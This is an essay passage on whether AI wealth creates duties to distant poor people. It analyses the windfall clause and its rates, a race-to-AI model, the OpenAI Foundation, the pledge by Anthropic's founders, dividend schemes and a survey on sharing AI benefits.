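The argument from cheap transfers gives a less certain answer. A could double B's income again by giving up 1% of its own, and if each doubling adds the same amount of welfare, B would gain about 69 times as much as A lost, just as it did at 10. But there is reason to doubt the formula at high incomes, because going from 500 to 1,000 might mean a bigger house and more holidays, while going from 10 to 20 might mean that nobody's child goes hungry. It would still be mean of A to refuse, since it would barely notice the cost. However, a bigger house is hard to call an extraordinary good, and Singer's weak principle only requires preventing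 very bad things.

Money may also be the wrong measure. Suppose A's AI has discovered a treatment that keeps people healthy until they are 120, at 5,000 a course. Everyone on A can easily afford it. People on B, who live to about 75, would have to save their entire income for ten years. Before the discovery, 75 years on an income of 500 would have counted as a very good life, and on Crisp's view it may still be close to enough. If the content of human rights grows with technology, as Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think, B's people could now have a claim to the treatment even though they lacked nothing the year before. And if most of the 5,000 is profit, A could let B make the treatment itself and lose almost nothing, because nobody on B would have bought it at that price.

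## The windfall clause: how it works and what it shows about the duty

In every case so far, A's people were already rich when someone asked them to share. Suppose the searchers on A had instead promised, before any of them found anything, to give away part of any enormous find. When the find came, B's people could appeal to the promise to claim a share, without needing a theory about luck or poverty. A *windfall clause* is a promise of this kind. An AI firm that signs one commits to giving away a set part of its profits if they ever become extremely large.

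### Origin and design

Bostrom suggested the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In his example, a firm's shareholders keep all its profits up to a trillion dollars a year, and everything above that goes to humanity as a whole. He thought the clause would cost a firm almost nothing to adopt, since hardly any firm would ever earn so much. His colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute liked the idea but did nothing with it for a while because they weren't sure company law allowed it. O'Keefe recalls in a Future of Life Institute podcast, *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* (2020), that they asked him to find out in the summer of 2018, when he was an intern. His findings were encouraging, and O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues turned the idea into a detailed proposal in *The Windfall Clause* (2020).

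In their version, a firm signs a contract with a *distributor*, which receives the money and spends it or passes it on. The amount the firm owes each year depends on its pre-tax profits, including those of its subsidiaries, as a share of gross world product, the total yearly output of the world economy. Using a share rather than a fixed sum makes sense because AI might make the whole economy much larger, and a trillion dollars in profit would then be less remarkable.

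The rates work like income tax brackets. A firm gives nothing from profits up to 0.1% of gross world product, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above that. O'Keefe and colleagues offer these rates only as an illustration. They included the 1% rate, which is about what a typical large American company already gives to charity, so that a firm would get used to paying small sums before it owed large ones.

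Suppose a firm's profits equal 5% of gross world product. It owes 1% of the profits between 0.1% and 1% of gross world product, and 20% of those between 1% and 5%. These amounts come to 0.009% and 0.8% of gross world product, for a total of 0.809%, or about 16% of the firm's profits. If gross world product is $120 trillion, roughly its present level, the firm earns $6 trillion and gives away $971 billion.

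| Profit as a share of gross world product | Profit | Owed | Share of profit owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $120 billion | Nothing | 0% |
| 1% | $1.2 trillion | $11 billion | 0.9% |
| 2% | $2.4 trillion | $251 billion | 10% |
| 5% | $6 trillion | $971 billion | 16% |
| 20% | $24 trillion | $8.2 trillion | 34% |

O'Keefe and colleagues sketch three possible distributors without choosing between them: a fund whose expert managers pay for the projects that improve people's lives most, a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary, and a group of teams that use AI to pursue the United Nations' development goals. The choice matters a great deal to the poor. An equal split of $971 billion among everyone alive would give each person a little under $120. If it all went to the 811 million people who live on less than $3.00 a day, they would get about $1,200 each, which would more than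 double the incomes of most of them.

To apply the rates to the islands, suppose A and B are the whole world and the extra 900 per head on A is one firm's profit. That profit is 89% of gross world product, so most of it falls in the top bracket, and the firm owes about 418 for each person on A. If an equal trust divides the money among everyone on both islands, A ends up with 791 per head and B with 219. If a fund sends it all to B, A has 582 and B has 428. Either way, B receives far more than the gift of 10 that doubled its income, though no real firm is likely to earn close to 89% of the world's income.

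### What Nvidia would owe

When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, the oil company Saudi Aramco was the only firm with profits above 0.1% of gross world product. Apple, the most profitable technology company of 2018, had earned about 0.06%. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI runs on, has since passed 0.1%.

Nvidia's current financial year runs from late January 2026 to late January 2027. Its operating income was $53.5 billion in the first quarter and $63.7 billion in the second, according to its summer results, and $77.5 billion in the third, according to its results for the quarter that ended in October. Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion in the last quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). If operating income is the same share of revenue in that quarter as in the third, it will total about $282 billion for the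 year.

The clause counts all profit before tax, which is probably somewhat higher than operating income. In the first quarter, Nvidia's net income *after* tax was $58.3 billion, more than its operating income, so it must have had other large gains. A reasonable guess for the whole year's pre-tax profit is $280 billion to $320 billion, or about 0.25% of gross world product. Nvidia would owe 1% of its profit above $120 billion, or between $1.6 billion and $2 billion. In the third quarter alone, it paid its shareholders $28.1 billion in dividends and share buybacks.

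The payment is small, but it would have grown quickly. Nvidia would have owed only about $100 million the year before, on an operating income of $130.4 billion. It would have to earn about four times as much as it does now to reach the 20% bracket.

Nvidia mostly sells chips to the companies that build AI systems, and a clause written for those companies might not cover it. If only AI developers signed, the clause would not apply to the largest AI profits so far.

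### Why signing early is cheap

A promise to pay an enormous sum may cost very little today if the payment is unlikely and far in the future. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a firm that in 2019 has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. They expect gross world product to be $268 trillion in 2060 (all figures are in 2010 dollars). If the firm succeeds, it will owe $488 billion a year.

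They then reduce the value of each payment by a tenth for every year before it is due, because investors in software companies expect a return of about 10% a year. Permanent payments of $488 billion a year would be worth about $4.9 trillion if they started at once, but only $65 billion if they started in 2060. Multiplying this by the 1% chance gives an expected cost of $649 million. (Dividing by 1.1 for each year, the more usual method, gives about $1.1 billion.) The drug company Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave away $447 million that year. So a leading AI firm could have promised hundreds of billions a year at an expected cost of about two years of Gilead's donations.

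The cost is low almost equally because the profits are unlikely and because they are far off, and both can change. If a firm today had a 10% chance of earning the same profits in ten years, the same promise would cost it about $170 billion by O'Keefe and colleagues' method. They warned in 2020 that a firm would become less willing to sign as its prospects improved. AI has since improved much faster than most people expected, so the cheapest time for the leading firms to sign has probably passed.

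### Why company law allows it

The directors of an American company have a legal duty to act in its interests, so they can't simply give its money away. O'Keefe and colleagues concentrate on Delaware, where many of the largest American companies are incorporated. Courts there let directors make gifts that might plausibly benefit the company, for instance by earning goodwill, as long as the amount is reasonable. To decide what is reasonable, the courts look at the tax code, which lets companies deduct gifts of up to 10% of their taxable income.

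A firm that earned 5% of gross world product would owe more than that. "The Windfall Clause" argues that a court should consider what the promise was expected to cost when the directors made it, as with stock options. In 2005 Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options that eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion. Investors had valued the whole company at about $100 million earlier that year, so paying him $5.3 billion then would have been absurd, but the options were worth far less at the time. A shareholder who objected to a windfall clause would also have to sue within about three years of the signing. Chinese law may be even more favorable to the clause, since it requires companies to "bear social responsibilities", although nobody can enforce that requirement.

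This defence works best for firms that sign early, because directors who sign when a windfall is close give away something valuable. It also requires directors to believe that signing is good for the company. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest several ways it might be. For example, talented researchers may prefer to work for a firm that has signed, and governments may be less inclined to seize its assets. Because a firm could sign for these good business reasons alone, its signature is poor evidence that it thinks it owes anyone a share.

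### Whether the clause would work

High rates could stop firms from making worthwhile investments. For example, a firm in the 20% bracket might have a project that would return 15% a year and investors who demand 10%. After a profits tax of 25%, the project returns 11.25%, so the firm goes ahead. If the clause takes another 3 points and the gift isn't tax-deductible, only 8.25% is left, and the firm drops the project. In the 50% bracket, 3.75% would be left. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that when profits are this high, sharing the gains matters more than encouraging further invention, and that the public helped to pay for AI by funding research and education. These reasons may justify the clause even though it would still prevent some worthwhile investments.

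Investors may also prefer rival firms that haven't signed. That could be worse than having no clause, because the firms most willing to share would be less likely to win. One proposed remedy is that a signatory pays in shares instead of cash and sells new investors a class of shares that gets paid first. But if new shares are exempt from the obligation, a young firm that raises most of its money after signing will leave the distributor with a claim to very little.

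Firms might also try to avoid the clause by moving their profits. The simplest method is to book them in a subsidiary, but the contract can count the whole group's earnings together. Selling the AI to a firm that hasn't signed wouldn't help much either. Suppose the AI is worth $3 trillion, of which the clause would take $2 trillion. The seller shouldn't accept less than $3 trillion, and the clause would apply to that price because it counts as profit. These answers seem sound for a firm that already owns something valuable, but they don't stop the founders from leaving early and starting a new company that never signs.

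A firm that has earned a windfall may be too powerful for anyone to enforce its pledge. It might bribe or threaten judges, or its own AI might be a better lawyer than anyone else has. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest choosing courts with a wide reach, making the firm pay the distributor's legal fees, and giving the distributor access to the same AI. These measures work only if the firm still obeys the courts, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that no contract can guarantee that.

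Even if the firm pays, someone has to decide how to spend the money. A few fund managers in charge of a trillion dollars a year would be among the most powerful people in the world. The proposed safeguards include managers from several countries, a ban on grants that mainly benefit a manager's own country, and an outside body with the right to sue managers who misuse the money. The clause also leaves the firm in control of the AI. In an earlier conference paper, also titled *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) accept that taxation might be better overall. Elected governments have more right than a private fund to decide how to use such sums, but they usually spend taxes on their own citizens. The main advantage of a windfall clause for people in B's position is that it can send money anywhere.

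Finally, the windfall may never come. Graylin (2026) argues in *The AGI Windfall Mirage* that competition will pass most of the gains from AI to the businesses that use it and then to consumers. If AI lets bakeries make ten times as much bread, a $4 loaf may end up costing 40 cents, and neither the bakeries nor the AI company will have made a fortune. Nvidia is already making enormous profits from AI, but Graylin expects chip suppliers to benefit only temporarily. O'Keefe and colleagues always thought a windfall was unlikely and meant the clause to apply only if one occurred. If Graylin is right, people who buy bread will benefit without any clause, but B's people can't buy A's bread while the islands are unconnected.

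The clause could also collect far less if several firms share a windfall. One firm with profits of 9% of gross world product would owe 1.6% of gross world product. Ten firms with profits of 0.9% each would owe only 0.08% between them, about a twentieth as much. If the people of B have a claim because they are poor or unlucky, it can hardly shrink to a twentieth because A's windfall went to ten firms instead of one.

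### A model of the race

Firms racing one another to build a dangerous technology might have a selfish reason to sign a windfall clause. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) add the clause to an existing mathematical model of such a race.

Each firm in the model has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the firm with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every firm with nothing. A number called *enmity* measures how much a firm minds losing to a rival. At 0.5, losing is half as bad as a disaster.

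When the firms know one another's capabilities, the leader chooses a level of safety equal to its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. Any more caution would let its rival overtake it.

Under a windfall clause, the firms pledge a share of the prize, *p*, to good causes, which makes winning less valuable and losing less painful. A second number, *d*, measures how much they mind seeing the money go there, on the same scale as enmity. The clause multiplies enmity by (1 − *p*)/(1 − *pd*). If the firms pledge half the prize and *d* is 0.3, enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.29, and the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.68. The leader must give away half of any prize it wins, but it is much more likely to survive and win one.

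Bova and colleagues also calculate firms' average payoffs when they must decide before knowing who is ahead. Their formulas give the following results for an enmity of 0.5, with capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2. A payoff of 1 means winning safely and keeping everything.

| | Two firms | Five firms |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster without a clause | 23% | 45% |
| Each firm's average payoff without a clause | 0.58 | 0.33 |
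| Chance of disaster if all pledge the whole prize | 0% | 0% |
| Highest *d* at which pledging the whole prize is worthwhile | 0.42 | 0.67 |

With five firms, signing is worthwhile even if they would rather see a rival win than the money go to the chosen causes. They have more reason to sign when the race is more dangerous.

Bova and colleagues find that a firm usually has no reason to change its mind about the clause once it knows that it is ahead. The leader in the earlier example, with a lead of 0.2 and a *d* of 0.3, would do best if everyone pledged about 68% of the prize. The race would then be completely safe, and the leader's payoff would rise from 0.40 to about 0.80. Only a leader so far ahead that it can already choose full safety gains nothing from a clause.

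These results depend on strong assumptions. In the model, the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, which today would have to include Chinese firms as well as American ones. The model also assumes that no firm can earn a windfall without risking disaster, that a disaster hurts all firms equally, and that the winner pays what it promised. Before the race ends, the leader in the example wants the clause because it makes everyone more careful. But once it has won safely, it could raise its payoff from 0.80 to 1 by refusing to pay, so it no longer has a selfish reason to keep its promise.

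The model includes only the firms' payoffs. Its result is the same whether the money goes to B's people or to an opera house on A, provided the firms like both causes equally. If they prefer opera, their payoffs are higher when the opera house gets the money. So the model may explain why rivals would agree to give money away, but not why they should give it to the poor.

### What a promise creates

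A promise gives someone a much more definite claim than most arguments about luck or need do. If A's firm has signed a windfall clause, it owes a particular sum on a particular date, and a court can make it pay. Once the firm has promised the money to B, it is also no longer free to send it to C, the third island.

A firm's signature on a windfall clause can't show that the firm already had a duty to share. People promise to do things they already ought to do, such as repaying a loan, and things they are free not to do, such as giving a friend their old car. Both kinds of promise bind them in the same way, so we can't tell from the signature which kind the firm has made. And if the promise is the only source of the duty, a firm that refuses to sign owes nothing, however rich it becomes.

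The promise also may not give B's people a claim of their own, since the firm makes its contract with the distributor. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a man who promises a friend to look after the friend's elderly mother. The mother will benefit, but Hart thought the man owed his duty to the friend. Likewise, the firm may owe the money to a fund without owing it to anyone on B, and the fund's managers may be free to spend it elsewhere. A trust is better for B's people in this respect, because they would be its beneficiaries and could hold the trustees to account.

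Even a signed clause might be evidence about what firms owed before they signed it. This might be because signing costs so little, because the clause is based on the idea that success is partly luck, or because firms that don't know who will win have reason to agree to share.

### Refusing a nearly free promise

If signing the clause costs almost nothing and might one day help billions of people, a firm that refuses seems to need a good excuse. This resembles the argument that rich people should give when it costs them little, except that the firm gives up only money it has a small chance of ever earning.

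However, low odds reduce the expected benefit of a promise as well as its expected cost. A 1% chance of paying $488 billion is also a 1% chance that someone will receive it. In the islands example, a gift of 10 from A did about 69 times as much good to B as harm to A. Making the gift only 1% likely divides both the expected good and the expected harm by 100, so the ratio is still 69 to one. If A would have no duty to give after the find, it is hard to see how low odds could create a duty to promise beforehand.

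A promise to share a future windfall may be a better bargain than an ordinary donation today, partly because of timing. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that shareholders discount distant payments heavily, but there is no good reason to count a child's life for less because she will be born in 2060. They add that a promise could reassure people now, even if the windfall never comes. The firm also has to pay only if it becomes enormously rich, when it would miss the money least.

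A firm might still have a decent excuse for refusing. It could reasonably fear losing investors to less generous rivals, or think that a tax would be fairer. Some people would deny that it needs an excuse. Suppose a neighbour asks you to promise a tenth of your winnings if you ever win more than a billion pounds in a lottery. You would lose almost nothing by agreeing, and it might be a little mean to refuse, but Nozick would say that it's your ticket and you needn't explain yourself. We can insist that a firm justify its refusal *to the people of B* only if we already believe that they have some claim on it.

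The low cost does weaken one later excuse. A firm that turned down the clause when it would have cost $649 million can't reasonably complain, after earning a windfall, that sharing would now cost hundreds of billions.

### Winning as luck

The word "windfall" originally meant fruit blown down by the wind, which people could gather without climbing. Under the clause, a firm that wins owes more than one that worked just as hard and lost. One might think a firm that signs it is admitting that its success would be partly luck.

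But ordinary income taxes also take more from people who earn more, and few taxpayers think that paying them is an admission of luck. We can explain the clause's rising rates by what a firm can afford, or by the fact that money does more good for the poor than for the rich. O'Keefe and colleagues mention the second reason, along with the view that great inequality is bad in itself. They don't argue that winners are merely lucky, and a firm could sign while believing it would deserve all of its windfall.

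Even if all the signatories sincerely thought that winning was luck, they might be expressing modesty rather than recognising a duty to share. Admitting the luck would make it harder for them to claim that they had earned the whole windfall, but, as Parfit pointed out about arbitrary advantages in general, we would still need a reason to give part of it to someone else.

### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

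Suppose that another island, D, is as rich as A was before the find. Each has 100 per head and an even chance of being the one that makes the find and rises to 1,000. If each doubling of income adds the same amount of welfare, the gamble is worth only as much to each island as a guaranteed income of 316. If they agree to share equally, each is guaranteed 550. They don't need to be generous or believe in equality to accept this, because either could be the one left with 100.

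An agreement like this can create a duty where there was none, and it might even matter for rivals who never signed one. If both would obviously have agreed, the loser can at least object that the winner is refusing terms it would have welcomed before it won.

B has 10 and no chance of making the find. If A and D let B join and divide everything equally, each island gets 370. That is still better for A and D than no agreement, but they can get 550 each by leaving B out. Self-interest therefore gives them a reason to insure each other, but not to include anyone who can't make the find. B's people also couldn't cause much trouble if ignored, so the firms' interest in political stability may not help them either.

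On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, O'Keefe suggests extending the argument to people who don't know whether they will live in an industrial country or one that developed later. They would probably want the gains from industry to be shared more equally than they are. This thought experiment is the *veil of ignorance*, and Rawls derived his difference principle from it. The economist John Harsanyi thought that people behind the veil would instead choose whatever gave the highest average welfare. For the islands, both principles would favour a large transfer to B. Someone with an even chance of being born on A or B would value that gamble no more than a guaranteed income of 100, and equal sharing would give them 505.

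This version includes B's people, but A's people, unlike rival firms in a race, already know where they stand. If we ask them to choose as if they didn't, we are assuming that they shouldn't benefit from where they were born. This is roughly what luck egalitarians believe, and Nozick denies it. Someone who accepts this assumption will think B should have been part of the agreement, but the race gives no further reason to accept it.

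Dworkin thought that insurance links brute luck and option luck. If two people face the same risk and both could buy insurance but only one does, the difference between them afterwards is option luck. A firm that could have signed a windfall clause, refused, and then lost the race is in the same position as the person who didn't insure. Nobody offered the people of B a place in the agreement, and they had nothing to offer in return for one because they had no chance of winning.

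## Whom today's promises and proposals to share would reach

No leading AI firm is known to have signed a windfall clause. Some firms and their founders have made looser commitments, and researchers, politicians and charities have proposed others. For each one, we can ask whether it covers people with no tie to the firm or its country, whether it binds anyone, how much it gives, and for what reason. The reason matters partly because it affects whom the givers will drop first if money runs short.

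### OpenAI's mission and its Foundation

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, "benefits all of humanity". Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) point out in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that Google DeepMind has a similar mission. "All of humanity" includes B's people. But a firm could claim to have done its part by selling a useful product in every country, and nobody on B could sue it for doing too little.

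The money behind OpenAI's mission is more definite. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later set up a company whose first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, with anything beyond that going to the nonprofit. This was rather like a windfall clause with a top rate of 100%. In October 2025, OpenAI replaced the arrangement with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the company and received a stake of about 26%. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's chair, Taylor (2025), valued that stake at about $130 billion. The foundation will get more shares if the company becomes valuable enough. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, Mowshowitz thought a fair exchange would have left the foundation with more than half.

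Even so, 26% is a lot. If we ignore taxes, it is a larger share of profits than O'Keefe and colleagues' illustrative windfall clause would take from any firm whose profits are below about 13% of gross world product. But the clause would send cash to an outside distributor every year, while the Foundation mostly owns shares and decides for itself how much to spend.

The OpenAI Foundation has so far spent little of what it owns. Its stake and rights to further shares were worth $167 billion at the end of 2025, and it gave away $41 million that year, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). That is about 0.025%, though the comparison is a little unfair because the Foundation started the year with only $14 million on hand. Nearly all the grants went to American community organisations. In *Update on the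 OpenAI Foundation* (March 2026), Taylor expected it to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. The Foundation has also committed $25 billion to curing diseases and making society resilient to AI, without saying by when.

The Foundation plans to pay for open health data and for research on deadly diseases that other funders neglect, which could help B a great deal. But none of its main programs is specifically for the world's poorest people.

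### The pledges of Anthropic's founders

The seven founders of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Those shares were worth $112 billion when the company went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its stock, worth about $75 billion at the same price, into a new Public Benefit Fund.

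B's people would be unwise to rely on the founders' pledge. The company's own filing describes it as voluntary and revocable, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). The estimated sum can also change quickly, since that article appeared only four weeks before the $112 billion figure. The founders haven't said when they will give the money or to whom, according to *Anthropic's Seven Cofounders Pledge 80% of Equity* (Focal News, 2026).

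Dario Amodei, the chief executive, explained in January that he was worried about "a level of wealth concentration that will break society", in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). Like O'Neill, he objected to what inequality does to people who live together. This is a good reason for very rich people to give their money away, but a weak one for giving it to B in particular. A gift of $112 billion to American universities would reduce the founders' wealth by as much as the same gift to B.

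Peter Singer told Pollard that the new AI fortunes are a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity to do something about extreme poverty. The size of these fortunes supports his claim. The OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's new fund have not promised to give 5% of their AI holdings to the world's poorest people each year, but if they did, they would give about $17.7 billion a year, almost as much as the $19.1 billion in grants that donor countries aimed at poverty in 2024.

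### Dividends for citizens

Governments can force people to pay, so most proposals for sharing AI wealth rely on them. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, sort the main ones by how much control they give people over capital:

- *Universal basic income.* The government sends everyone cash. People influence the companies that produce it only by voting for those who tax and regulate them.
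- *A sovereign wealth fund.* The government owns shares, so it can vote as a shareholder and collect dividends even if a company moves abroad.
- *Universal basic capital.* Citizens own the shares themselves.
- *Universal basic capital with kill switches.* Citizens own actual machines and can shut them down, much as workers can go on strike today.

The argument for giving people more control is that governments and firms may stop supporting citizens whose work they no longer need. Trammell and Ho think this worry may be too pessimistic, since rich countries already make large transfers to people who are too old or disabled to work. But the two can see why someone would want a stronger guarantee.

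Philanthropy ranks below all of these because it gives the recipients no control over capital. Trammell and Ho imagine robot owners who keep giving because the other owners expect it and each wants to keep the others' cooperation. A shock could end this arrangement, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on it. But B's people aren't citizens of A, so they can hope only for philanthropy unless A's government includes them in one of the other schemes.

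Most plans that politicians and companies are discussing don't include distant, unconnected people. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a public fund to take half of the leading AI companies and pay dividends to Americans. OpenAI has proposed a fund that would give Americans an automatic stake in AI companies. If A adopted Sanders's plan, its people might divide the windfall much more equally, but their average income would still be 1,000 and B's would still be 10.

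Sanders's argument for his dividend applies to many more people than would receive it. *How an AI Commons Fund can deliver UBI for All*, by the campaign group Equal Right, explains that he thinks AI companies have taken a public resource, the writing and knowledge of billions of people, most of whom aren't American. The dividend would go to a Texan who had never been online but not to a Kenyan who labelled the training data. Defenders could say that a government should put its own citizens first, but that is a different argument from Sanders's, and it doesn't explain why the Kenyan should get nothing.

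Norway treats its oil similarly. It taxes oil at 78%, and its fund now holds more than $2 trillion for current and future Norwegians. This is an admirable way to share good luck within a country. Norway also gives foreign aid, but people in Malawi don't own any of the fund.

### Dividends for everyone

The Windfall Trust, a nonprofit, wants a scheme that is not limited by national borders. Yelizarova's *The Missing Institution* proposes a *global dividend*, a regular payment to every person in the world. It would start with the poorest communities and extend to others as the money grew, so B's people would be among the first to receive it.

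Yelizarova wants people to have a legal right to the payments and compares two existing schemes. Alaska pays each resident between $1,000 and $2,000 in a typical year from its oil revenue, but the state can reduce the payment when its budget is tight. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians pays its members between $3,000 and $6,000 twice a year from casino revenue. Tribal law protects these payments and puts children's shares in trust until they grow up.

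Paying $1,000 a year to each of the 811 million people living on less than $3.00 a day would cost $811 billion a year, more than twice the value of the OpenAI and Anthropic holdings. Yelizarova suggests that a fund could own shares in AI companies, charge firms that replace their workers, or receive taxes from governments. She thinks the windfall clause would need tighter definitions and stronger enforcement to help. Equal Right suggests levying 10% to 15% of AI companies' revenue above $1 billion. OpenAI, with revenue of about $50 billion a year, would owe $4.9 billion to $7.4 billion, or $6 to $9 for each of those 811 million people.

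Yelizarova says the dividend isn't charity, because AI is built on public data, shared infrastructure and knowledge accumulated over centuries. Like Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's tree-of-knowledge argument, this argument doesn't give B's people a claim to the dividend. Any case for including them in the fund would have to be based on their poverty or bad luck.

### Letting everyone invest

Bostrom has proposed *open global investment*, under which people and governments around the world could buy shares in the companies developing advanced AI. The companies would still have to follow the laws of the country they are in. Shareholders would have a legal claim to their part of the profits, which is more than most of the other schemes offer.

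Suppose A had let B's people invest in its search before the find, and each person on A had put in 50 and each person on B 1. B's people would own about 2% of the find and receive nearly 18 each every year, which would raise their income from 10 to almost 28. But they would have had to risk a tenth of a year's income on a search that might well have failed, and anyone too poor to save would get nothing. The investment would also connect the islands. Even Nozick would agree that B's people were entitled to their dividends, but only because they had bought shares.

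Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI risk, objects that the proposal makes it seem legitimate for founders and early investors to end up with enormous wealth and influence. He thinks they have made human extinction more likely, and says he turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, when it was worth about $1 billion, to avoid contributing to that risk. Bostrom replies that we should be reluctant to take money retroactively from people who followed the existing rules, but that governments could still tax the largest gains more heavily, for example with an extra 10% on gains above a trillion dollars. This tax would partly answer Dai's objection, but B's people would benefit only if the government that collected it sent some of the money abroad.

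In *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, Huang and Manning favor spreading skills, electricity, internet access and ownership before AI transforms the economy, rather than redistributing wealth afterwards. They fear that by the time redistribution becomes necessary, the people who control AI will be powerful enough to refuse it. This is a particular danger for B, which has no vote on A and won't have anything A needs.

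### What people say they want

In early 2026 the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group, worked with the Windfall Trust to ask 1,041 people in 64 countries about sharing AI wealth. The group's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports that 64% said a global fund should first serve the regions where people are poorest, even if AI isn't the cause of their poverty. It also reports that 65% wanted to start where need is greatest, even if that made distribution slower.

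Asked why people should share AI's benefits, 46% of respondents said that AI is built on shared human knowledge, and 32% said that sharing would compensate people for lost jobs. Only 13% said that companies owe people for using their personal data. Many people therefore seem to think that shared knowledge justifies the fund but that need should decide who gets the money first. These views are consistent, and giving priority to need would put B among the first to receive money.

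But the questions assumed that a global fund already existed. Someone can want such a fund to help the poorest first and still vote against a tax to pay for it. The sample also leaves out the people most like B's. Everyone in it had reliable internet access, 67% were under 35, and the Collective Intelligence Project says the survey isn't nationally representative.

Respondents also gave conflicting answers about cash. If AI automated many jobs, 57% would want free public services for their own community and only 10% would want cash. But 67% thought a global fund should send cash directly to people. The Collective Intelligence Project suspects respondents want public services but don't trust governments to provide them, since 56% distrusted their own government.

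### What governments want in return

Dennis and colleagues find three motives for sharing AI internationally: helping poorer countries grow, letting them develop and control technology for themselves, and pursuing geopolitical goals. As an example of the third, the United States might offer access to AI to countries that help enforce its export controls or adopt its preferred safety standards.

A bargain may last longer than a gift because the giver also benefits, but B has little to bargain with. If a rival island wanted to use B's harbour, A might start sharing with B, then stop if the rival lost interest. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, suggest that India could demand good terms because it is OpenAI's second-largest market. A small, poor country has no comparable market to bargain with.

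The sums are also small. In 2024 the United States pledged $100 million to a partnership for training and wider access to AI in developing countries, which is about 12 cents for each person living on less than $3.00 a day.

The United Nations has more reason to care about countries with nothing to offer. In 2024 its advisory body on AI recommended a global fund to help countries that can't afford computing power, data and training. The fund would depend on voluntary donations, and it would reach B's poorest people only indirectly because, as Dennis and colleagues note, sharing the resources used to build AI may first benefit a country's AI developers.

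The Catholic Church has an older argument that requires no connection or bargain. It teaches that the goods of the earth are meant for everyone, and that the right to private property is subordinate to this purpose. Pope Leo XIV, who wrote the encyclical *Magnifica humanitas*, inherits this doctrine and Aquinas's view that the rich owe their surplus to the poor. On this view, A owes B something simply because B's people are poor and A has more than it needs, though the doctrine doesn't specify how much.

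| Scheme | Does it cover B? | Is it binding? | Size | Stated ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Yes, in its mission | It must serve the mission, but owes B no particular sum | $167 billion in holdings | AI should benefit all of humanity |
| Anthropic founders' pledge | Only if the founders choose | No | $112 billion at the first share price | Concentrated wealth could break society |
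| Sanders's fund | No | Yes, if it becomes law | Half of the leading AI companies | AI companies took a public resource |
| Global dividend | Yes, among the first | Yes, if governments create the right | No funding yet | AI is built on shared knowledge |
| Open global investment | Only those who buy shares | Yes | Depends on what they buy | Investors own what they paid for |
| UN fund | Yes, mostly through institutions | No, donors volunteer | Depends on donors | Development and self-determination |

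### When sharing AI is dangerous

A might refuse to share its AI because someone could use it to make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Dennis and colleagues take this objection seriously. They also cite research suggesting that sharing technology can make a race more dangerous, because a country that was too far behind to compete may decide it now has a chance.

B's people have good reason to share this concern. If a terrorist used A's model to design a disease, the disease could spread to B, which has fewer doctors. B's people might reasonably ask A not to share the model.

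But this isn't a reason for A to keep the profits. A can offer its AI as a service, refuse dangerous requests and cut off people who misuse it. It can also send a program that only checks clinicians' diagnoses, or send money. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) combines redistribution, help with building local skills and technology, and measures to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading.

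However, if A can cut off a dangerous user, it can also cut off B. Once B's clinics rely on A's AI, A could threaten to withdraw it unless B signs an unfavourable treaty. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country could be worse off after losing such help than if it had never received it. A could reduce this risk by giving B permanent copies of models too weak to be dangerous, offering the strongest models as a service, and paying money into a fund A doesn't control.

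If AI becomes so capable that A can't safely hand over copies, A will have to provide services or money, which cost more. The argument from cheap transfers would then be weaker, unless AI had also made A rich enough to afford them easily.
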